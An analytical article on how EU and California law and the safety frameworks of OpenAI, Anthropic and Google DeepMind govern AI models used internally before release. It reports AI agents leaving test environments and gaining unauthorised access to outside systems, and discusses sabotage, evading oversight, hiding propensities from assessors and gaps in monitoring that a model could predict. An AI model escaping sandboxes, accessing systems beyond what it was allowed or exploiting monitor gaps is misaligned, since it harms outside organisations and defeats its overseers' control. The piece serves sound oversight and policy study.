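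Article 2(6), which exempts models that exist for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, could widen that gap. A model that staff use for legal work and programming, and that customers will later buy, hardly fits that description, but a model that a company keeps permanently to run AI experiments has a much better claim. The easiest internal use to exempt may therefore be the one that worries researchers most, using AI to speed up the development of more capable AI. Pistillo singles out this exception as particularly complex, and its scope may depend on whether commercial AI development counts as scientific research.

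Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing. That seems right, and Scannell's "very clearly" is too strong to cover every case. The phrase fits a self-contained test of a model that never reaches the market much better than it fits months of staff use followed by a European launch.

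### The Commission's inquiries

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this a practical dispute. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies were testing the models at the time. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) entered into force on 10 August. The Act set out how the Commission would examine models and conduct cases that could end in fines.

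Soares reported in September that the Commission had sent AI providers its first formal requests for information, covering security, independent testing and monitoring after release. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents that it judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in general terms without naming the companies.

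Her description of the questions, which Constantin also reports, shows that the AI Office was interested in more than released products. In its questions about security, it asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss loss of control, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

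As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that it was preparing to do so, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. If the Commission adopts that theory and wins, companies will have to account to the EU for at least some of what happens before release.

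Soares writes that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. If so, Brussels appears to read the Act's duty to report incidents as covering at least some events during testing.

The available remedies work better for released models. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, at least 15 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. It can also restrict or recall a model on the EU market, but a recall has no effect if the model was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another. He suggested that regulators specify safeguards in advance, such as restrictions on internet access until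 a company has solved its safety problems.

### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of such a model, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put them in place.

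OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

The dispute was therefore mainly about which capabilities triggered the rule requiring safeguards, with internal deployment in the background. The rule covered large-scale use by staff, but the complaint followed a public release. Zach Stein-Perlman had noticed the same ambiguity about capabilities in 2025, when it was only a flaw in a voluntary document, but under SB 53 it could determine whether a company had broken the law.

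### The companies' compliance frameworks

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and sabotage by AI systems. Covering sabotage makes the framework relevant to staff use, because sabotage is mainly a danger from models at work inside a company.

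OpenAI made a similar division in 2026. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it maintains under the EU's Code. When announcing it on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has now given that title to the newer document, which does not contain the clause behind the Midas Project's complaint. Since the split, a similar complaint would have to show that the Preparedness Framework is also legally binding, or that OpenAI broke one of the more general promises in the newer document. OpenAI did not give this legal effect as a reason for the split, and a company that must satisfy two legal systems has an ordinary reason to write a separate document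 for them.

The new framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models deployed internally, "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". That phrase comes almost directly from SB 53, where it follows the word "including". California asks companies to manage catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives evasion of oversight as an example, whereas OpenAI limits its coverage of internal use to that example. If an executive used an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack, the model would not be evading oversight, so the framework's risk assessments would not clearly cover the risk. Its security rules might still help, since they include screening staff and monitoring for unusual activity.

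OpenAI's framework has looser rules on timing than the Code. OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". It commits to automated evaluations before deployment, which could mean before staff use for the internal models the framework covers. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that it could also refuse. But the framework does not require this decision at any particular point in training.

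OpenAI also says that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations. It gives two possible triggers, the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. Testing at release comes too late to cover earlier use by staff. The second trigger could apply to a checkpoint, but only once OpenAI already has reason to suspect a change in risk, which is the same difficulty as in the Preparedness Framework's rule on testing during development. The framework does not mention checkpoints, and its examples omit two of the triggers the Code suggests, training compute and the start of staff access.

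One provision does cover models that become more dangerous without any change to their weights. For models subject to the EU's rules, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update its report as appropriate if it has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold. Its examples include further post-training and a change in how the model is used or integrated into OpenAI's own systems. Giving a released model control over training runs, for instance, could call for a new assessment.

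The most concrete measures protect unreleased models from theft. OpenAI encrypts the weights, logs access and requires several people to approve it. It also runs models in sandboxes that restrict outbound connections by default. The framework lists this restriction among its protections against insiders, although it is also supposed to keep a model from reaching other people's computers during a test. OpenAI published the framework less than two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

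## How Anthropic brought internal models into its Risk Reports (from February 2026)

Anthropic has a compliance framework to satisfy the law and a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It rewrote the voluntary policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and requires the company to publish an analysis of the risks from some models that only its staff use. Earlier versions tied public disclosure to a model's release. But version 3.0 also dropped the commitment to test models on a schedule, which had required a full assessment after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of other improvements.

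Under the new policy, Anthropic produces two main documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists planned improvements to safeguards, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. The Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers what the company's models can do, how they behave, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February, and the latest known version is 3.4.

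| Version | In effect from (2026) | Changes that matter for internal models |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Introduces Risk Reports and a 30-day rule for some internal models |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated research; confirms that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request an outside review of a Risk Report |
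| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises when Anthropic must analyse a single model between reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Lets a report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication |

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make a case about misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this work, but wrote that ruling out that ability was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. With Risk Reports, Anthropic now does this generally, describing the risk whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

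In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The main reason it gave was competition. The earlier policy had committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

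For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends safeguards that would prevent even malicious insiders with the highest level of access from getting significant help in causing a catastrophe. It suggests controls that would apply to everyone, including the chief executive. This would be a strong safeguard against insider misuse, but it is only a recommendation, and the company's own plan for the same threshold is more modest. Anthropic will keep central logs of all critical AI development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, test its models' alignment and report what it finds.

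Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Both promises require Anthropic to know a lot about competitors' unreleased work, and it admits that it will often lack this information.

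The competition argument is a much stronger reason not to promise a pause than to drop the testing schedule, since a developer can test a checkpoint without stopping the training run. Anthropic also wrote that it could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. That explanation is more relevant to testing, but a company can commit to a testing date without naming the tests.

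### Which internal models a report covers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), each Risk Report covers every model that was public on the report's coverage date, which is no more than 30 days before publication. It covers an internally deployed model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research, and that these risks are significantly greater than those of models in an earlier Risk Report.

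High-stakes misalignment concerns models that have wide access to sensitive systems and could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with evidence about their safety. Automated research concerns models that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers, though Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research.

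Models that Anthropic is "deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research" always qualify for a Risk Report, but this rule probably leaves out most staff use. If hundreds of engineers give tasks to a coding agent and check its work, the agent is not doing fully autonomous research, so a report covers it only if Anthropic decides that its risks are "significantly" greater, a term the policy does not define.

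Version 3.0 had a wider criterion, covering internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. A footnote tied these risks to all the policy's thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons, whereas version 3.4 names only misalignment and automated research. A staff-only model that could replace the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon, but was no better than its predecessors at AI research, would have met the February criterion but not the current one. This narrowing is not explicit in Anthropic's changelog. The closest entry, for version 3.3, is that the company "refines" its approach to analyses between reports.

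Anthropic's view that jailbreaks are a bigger danger than theft partly supports the omission, because a staff-only model has no public users to jailbreak it. But internal access can be wide. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not covered the contractor chats for eleven months. The disclosure shows that a large group of people can end up with weaker safeguards than the public has, though it doesn't show that any contractor sought help with such weapons.

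Anthropic must assess every model in a report for all the listed threats, which narrows the gap. An internal model that qualifies for a report because of its research ability will therefore also get a biological assessment.

### When the 30 days begin

Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports if an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. It must do so within 30 days of determining this, however long staff have been using the model.

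Anthropic staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect, and the company published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April. A 30-day deadline counted from staff use would have fallen on 26 March. The actual rule counts from the date of Anthropic's determination, so the system card was on time if the company made that determination on or after 8 March. A determination on 31 March would have moved the deadline to 30 April. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the date of a determination, so outsiders may be unable to check whether it met the deadline.

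The wait can be much longer. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, and the next one is due by 14 February 2027. If staff started using a new model on 16 July and Anthropic reached its determination only while preparing the next report, the public might first read about the model almost seven months after staff got it. If Anthropic never made the determination, it would not have to report on the model while the model remained internal.

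Small gains add up under this rule because Anthropic compares each new internal model with models it has already analysed publicly. But a system card counts as public analysis, so each major release can raise the baseline for the next internal model.

In February's version 3.0, the 30-day rule applied to every internal model that qualified for a Risk Report, including any that did fully autonomous research. Version 3.4 restates the criterion in the 30-day rule without saying that it covers, at a minimum, models that do such research. These models must still appear in the next report, but it is less clear that they automatically start the 30 days.

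Anthropic reviews its decisions to deploy these models internally after making them. If it gives staff a qualifying model between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. This review could expose a bad decision and improve the next one, but by then staff may have used the model for months. The only control the policy sets in advance is that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions. The policy does not require any particular test before that approval.

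### Testing without a schedule

Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to test a model in training after a set amount of compute or time. It also does not require staff to wait for test results. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the risks, and each report must include capability and alignment tests of every model it covers. A checkpoint therefore falls under the policy if staff use it for real work and it meets the internal criterion, but not if it is used only in training and testing. Anthropic may still test such checkpoints for other reasons, such as its commitments under the EU's Code of Practice.

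Because there is no schedule, much depends on the company's determination, and the evidence for it has become less objective. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated many of the company's most concrete tests, meaning it scored too close to the maximum for them to measure further gains. The company then had to rely more on noisy trends in past performance and on the subjective impressions of staff.

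METR found a similar weakness in the first Risk Report, from February 2026, which covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

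The threshold for automated research has also been hard to define. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, Anthropic's models can cross it in two ways:

- They could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

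At double the rate, a ninefold yearly scaleup would become 81-fold, because progress compounds. Anthropic would not count a case in which AI tools only made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, because the trend might then continue without accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a runaway process. But a company in that position would rely heavily on its internal models, and sabotage would do the most damage then, so the misalignment criterion would have to bring those models into a report.

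METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data about the company. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. Unlike Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. The review was published on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covered.

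### Mythos Preview before and during staff use

Early signs during the training of Mythos Preview suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic therefore held, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff an early version for widespread use. The review, which Anthropic's policy did not require, was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage internal systems.

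*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes Anthropic's acknowledgement that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the check, in monitored staff use. Long tasks with network access were hard to test in a day. The institute accepts that testing before deployment is necessary but wants companies to rely more on staged access, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The case supports the objection that some faults appear only in real work. Employees working on the company's own systems were the first to encounter these faults in this case.

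Most results in the system card came from the final snapshot, but staff had first received an earlier version. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test. Expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helped people took longer, so the company ran them on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It then compared automated scores to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model.

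That is a sensible compromise, because slow studies can begin before training ends and quick tests can then show whether the studies' results still apply. It works only while the quick tests can still detect an improvement, because if both snapshots score near the maximum, similar scores are weak evidence that their abilities are similar.

Late in its evaluations, Anthropic also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too heavily on its monitoring of the model's written reasoning. In a separate report on misalignment, published as part of the new policy, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. It did not think its errors posed significant safety risks at this level of capability, but wrote that more capable models would require more rigour.

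### Model 2 in the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes notes on unreleased models and a section on review before internal deployment. Anthropic described two unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and the company did not expect to use it widely. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better for internal work.

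Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding and agentic work. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates without intending to release. If its policy had required reports only at release, the public might never have heard of Model 2.

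Model 2's lead varied by test. On a general index of capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. In another test, models had to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3%, Mythos Preview on 54.8% and Model 2 on 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. A company that relied on the general index alone could miss an improvement in the ability that matters most for internal use.

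The policy lets Anthropic include models voluntarily, so the presence of Model 2 does not establish how large a difference the company considers significant.

Before wide staff use, Anthropic tried Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls. It also held a formal review, which Mowshowitz describes as much shorter than the assessment for a release and mostly a discussion among key people. Such reviews rely mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints. Mowshowitz welcomed the review but suggested that the main assessment should perhaps happen at this stage, since internal deployment may be the most dangerous stage. He is probably right about sabotage. An earlier assessment would help less if it still relied on older checkpoints, which may behave differently from the version that staff receive.

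Once staff had the models, Anthropic used other AI models to monitor them. One monitor checked the outputs of most internal users' work with common agent tools. Another checked a 25% sample of the steps in common coding tools where the model might take a consequential action. A second stage filtered out false alarms, and researchers reviewed about 50 transcripts a week by hand. The system did not cover some agent work, and Anthropic admitted that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict these gaps. Under the policy, once Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either maintain the safeguard or track and report noteworthy changes.

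Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report both covers a model over the automated-research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust had not requested one for the August report.

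### Mythos 5.2 and the pause on releases

METR (2026), an outside tester, evaluated an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It based this on access to the model, a questionnaire Anthropic filled in and an interview with a researcher.

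METR's date does not show whether Anthropic's engineers had already begun the software migrations that they completed with the model before its release. Only Anthropic's own determination that a model poses significantly greater risks can start the 30-day period, so METR's finding did not start it, and a more capable model does not always pose such risks. The system card updated the earlier analysis of misalignment risk, as *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes. If this update was the first public analysis of the model's risks, and Anthropic had determined that those risks were significantly greater, it met the deadline only if it made that determination on or after 10 October.

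The rules for internal models became more important in November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish article, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part was the automated-research threshold, a heavily redacted Risk Report covering such a model would need outside review.

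On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy has two triggers for an analysis between reports. One is the public deployment of a significantly more capable model, which will rarely happen during a pause on releases. Whether the public learns about a stronger model that staff are using will then depend mainly on the other trigger, which starts with Anthropic's own determination and excludes chemical and biological weapons.

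## How Google DeepMind separated high-risk internal use from further development (April 2026)

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026, requires a review before employees use certain models for work that could lead to severe harm, but lets the company continue training the same models without one. Google DeepMind's rules depend more on what staff do with a model than Anthropic's, which require a report on an internal model only if Anthropic judges it significantly riskier than those it has already analysed. Version 3.1 is the latest known version, as it is the newest on Google DeepMind's own list and *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported that it was still current in late September.

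The new version adds Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark a risk of "significant but not severe" harm and sit below the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which mark a risk of severe harm. Flynn and colleagues wrote in an update to their 2025 announcement that TCLs should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. One TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other, for "stealth and situational awareness", covers models that might undermine human control, and it matters most for internal use. Google has also merged misalignment, which version 3.0 covered only by way of illustration, with machine learning research into one domain and set conditions for both.

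### A light check after training, a full one before release

Google runs its risk process on various checkpoints and versions of a model, "as appropriate, throughout the model development process". This wording allows testing at any time but doesn't set dates, which come from the rules on two assessments.

The lighter of these, the "material capability change assessment", happens when a post-training run ends. Staff use a checkpoint's origin, size, general benchmark scores and the types of data it handles to decide whether it has improved enough to need a full assessment. They may also run quick tests for dangerous abilities.

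The full version is the "critical capability assessment". Testers work through specific threat scenarios, give the model the tools and computation that its users will probably give it, and judge how close it is to each threshold. This assessment is due before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Before Google releases a later version, it repeats the full assessment only if both of these conditions hold:

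- the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance;
- Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

In version 3.0, the first condition alone was enough to require a full assessment. Google can now release a version that writes much better code without one if it thinks its safety argument still holds. The new test is also somewhat circular. Google's example of an increase that undermines the argument is a model reaching a CCL that the previous version had not, but the company uses the full assessment to find out whether a model has reached a CCL. The quick tests could solve this problem, which is a good reason to make them compulsory.

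For the light check, Google staff compare each checkpoint with the last one that had a full assessment. This is a better baseline than the previous checkpoint because it captures small gains that add up over several updates. If three updates each add four points to a model's benchmark score after its full assessment, the third update counts as a gain of 12 points.

The light check is a firmer commitment than the one it replaced, but it covers less. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the end of a pretraining or post-training run "may" trigger capability tests. It now writes that it conducts the check when a post-training run ends, though the glossary adds "typically". It no longer mentions the end of pretraining. Neither version calls for a check partway through a run, so a model like Olmo 3.1, which came out of 21 extra days of reinforcement learning, would be checked only at the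 end.

The definition of a new model is important here. Google treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run", which presumably means pretraining. All versions post-trained from one pretrained base would then count as a single model, however much stronger the later ones become.

Under this definition, a literal reading of the rules doesn't require any assessment of a new model until Google is ready to release it, even if engineers have worked with it for months. A model from a new pretraining run has no earlier checkpoint that had a full assessment, so the light check has no baseline. The conditions for repeating the full assessment apply only to versions that Google is about to deploy externally. Google could use its previous generation as the baseline, and it probably does something similar, since its researchers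 will want to know how good the new model is anyway.

### Which uses need safeguards

Once an assessment finds that a model has reached a threshold, Google develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk. An "appropriate governance function" must find that risk acceptable before the deployment goes ahead. If the model has reached a CCL, the deployment also needs a safety case. The table shows where Google requires these steps.

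| Threshold reached | External deployment | High-risk internal deployment | Other internal deployment | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (CBRN, cyberattacks or manipulation) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stealth TCL | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Machine learning research CCLs | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Google does make adequate security against theft a condition of further development, as well as deployment, for every threshold in the table. For the misuse CCLs it recommends "Security Level 2+", which starts from a standard by the research organisation RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But it can accept less if, for example, the model's security matches that of other models with similar capabilities. If those include competitors' models, Google could justify weak security on the grounds that its competitors' security is also weak.

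The exemption for further development makes sense when the danger is misuse by outsiders, but less so for misalignment, because a partly trained model can reach real systems from a poorly isolated training environment. Google writes that it also applies safeguards during training, but does not make them a condition of continuing. Inadequate security is the only finding that would count against further training, and even then Google does not explicitly commit to stopping.

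### From "large-scale" to "high-risk"

Google's glossary defines internal deployments as "model releases restricted to Google employees for internal use". A high-risk internal deployment is one for "use cases with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". The glossary gives two examples, building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research.

The "high-risk" test in version 3.1 fits the risk of sabotage better than version 3.0's undefined term "large scale". Suppose ten researchers have an agent that can edit training code, and 100,000 employees have a chatbot that summarises their meetings. The agent is high-risk under version 3.1, but it probably was not a large-scale deployment under version 3.0. The chatbot was a large-scale deployment but is probably not high-risk.

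It is harder to apply, though, because someone has to judge in advance what staff will do with the model. A general programming agent could go from working on a web page to working on the training code without a new "release". It is also unclear when help with research becomes automation. Most use by Google's AI researchers is high-risk if automation includes work where an engineer checks every change, but very little is if only unsupervised work counts. The definition mentions only employees, so it does not clearly cover contractors, or a model that another AI system calls without a person in between.

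The stealth TCL also widens the review. Under version 3.0, staff use of a model required a review only if the model's AI research ability made it dangerous. Dangerous hacking ability still doesn't require a review by itself, but a model that has it now needs one for high-risk work if it is also good at evading oversight.

### Whether the review can come in time

Suppose a new model finishes post-training in March, Google's engineers start using it to automate experiments in April, and the company plans to release it in September. The April use is high-risk, so the governance function must approve it in advance if the model has reached the stealth TCL. But the full assessment that would show whether the model has reached that level is not due until September.

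Google can avoid the problem by testing in March, as a careful company would, but its framework has no rule that keeps unassessed models out of high-risk work. Each of Google's conditions for acceptable risk depends on an assessment's findings, so none of them applies to a model that has not been assessed.

Alert thresholds partly address this problem. Google sets one slightly below each CCL to flag that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If the current public model crosses the threshold, the company can plan for the next model before anyone uses it. This works only if the gap between the threshold and the CCL is larger than the gain between assessments. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the CCL is 100, the alert threshold is 90, and each new model scores 30% higher than the last. A model that scores 80 triggers no alert, but its successor scores 104 and is already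 over the CCL when staff get it. The same happens from any starting score between 77 and 90. To prevent this, Google would have to set the threshold at about 77 (100 ÷ 1.3), which is hard to reconcile with its glossary's description of alert thresholds as "marginally" below the CCL.

Google may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress is too fast for the margin. But its framework gives no figure for the margin or the testing interval. It also sets alert thresholds only for CCLs, so the stealth TCL has none.

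The stealth TCL has its own safeguard. A model reaches this level if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra measures. From then on, Google periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including the risk from high-risk internal use. If the risk would otherwise be unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. These assessments do not depend on a release, so they can cover a model used only inside the company.

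They still begin only after someone has found that the model reached the TCL, and Google sets no interval between them. Google could avoid waiting for that finding by presuming that every successor to a model at the TCL has also reached it, since a newer model is unlikely to be worse at understanding its situation, but the framework does not require this.

Google can also accept the risk without extra safeguards if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. That judgment is a weak basis for accepting the risk from a model at the stealth TCL, because such a model may be able to hide its propensities from its assessors.

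*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at the research group GovAI, describes the update as an improvement overall, mainly because of the TCLs and the higher security standard. But the reviewer called the definition of the stealth TCL "notably vague" and could not tell which evaluations would decide whether a model had reached it. The phrase "cannot rule out" at least means that doubt counts towards reaching the threshold, though Google's own staff decide how much doubt there is.

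The reviewer also found the governance section thin, because Google does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. That is a bigger weakness for internal use than for release, since people outside the company may never learn that it made a decision. Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, did not appear to have written a separate compliance framework, which the reviewer tentatively welcomed. If version 3.1 is also Google's framework under California's SB 53, the meaning of loose terms such as "as appropriate" and "periodic" could become a legal question.

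### A threshold that a model can reach only through use

Google kept version 3.0's wording for acceleration level 1, the lower of its two research CCLs. A model reaches this level only if it has "been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster as a result, so this CCL still cannot trigger a review until the acceleration has happened.

Google measures acceleration this way for two reasons. It expects the speed-up to come from systems of models built into its workflows, so testing one model in isolation could be misleading. It also does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress is a good guide to what its models make possible. Both reasons are sensible, but a measurement made after the acceleration has happened cannot help Google decide whether the use should begin.

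Google's recommended protection against theft comes late for the same reason. It applies only once a model reaches this CCL, and by then the model has already accelerated research at the company. Google recommends Security Level 3, a higher standard than for the misuse CCLs, because a thief could use the model to develop more powerful ones.

Replacing models frequently would make the threshold even harder to reach. If a change in the pace of research takes six months to become clear and staff get a new model every three months, each model will be out of use before anyone can show that it met the definition.

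Google also dropped version 3.0's phrase about whether a model "will meet" a CCL, which had offered a possible way around the problem. An alert threshold could still give some warning, since Google may base one on expert judgement or early signs that research is speeding up. The higher research CCL, full automation, still depends on what a model *can* do, so Google can test for it before using the model.

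### Google's view of its own employees

Google requires no deployment safeguards against misuse by its staff beyond its "baseline controls", such as background checks and access restrictions. It considers these controls effective against insider misuse at its present misuse thresholds, and sufficient "at this stage".

Yet Google does treat insiders as potential thieves. Its suggested measures for Security Level 2+ include dedicated insider risk teams and identity checks for people with sensitive access. Someone willing to steal a model might also be willing to misuse it without copying it. Background checks and access restrictions limit who can use a model, but they don't show what authorised employees ask it to do. Logs and monitoring would, and Google may well have them for other reasons. Anthropic's lighter rules for its own staff relied on monitoring as well as access controls.

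### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google's handling of Gemini 4 Argon shows some of these rules in practice. On 30 September 2026, the company announced that it would withhold the model from the public for the time being and release it only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the group consisted of vetted cyber defenders, who got access without guardrails.

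Under version 3.1, Google may skip the full assessment before a "low-risk" external deployment, which it defines as a small, private release to particular groups or organisations. The governance function must first find the remaining risk acceptable, which it can do even if the model has reached a CCL, provided there is a safety case. The release to cyber defenders may have been small and private enough to qualify, although "low-risk" is an odd description for the release of a model without guardrails. Even if the release qualified, Google may not have used the exception.

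Google also said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide, so someone had used the model for real work by the day of the announcement. If Google's own staff did that work, it was internal deployment, and the misuse thresholds would not have required any deployment safeguards, however good the model was at hacking.

Google DeepMind published its safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October, the same day it last updated Argon's entry in its *Model cards*. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), also from October, gives the fullest account. About 30 of its pages cover loss of control, including assessments against the CCLs and the TCL and a separate assessment of the model's alignment. Eleven months earlier, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*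 (Google DeepMind, 2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

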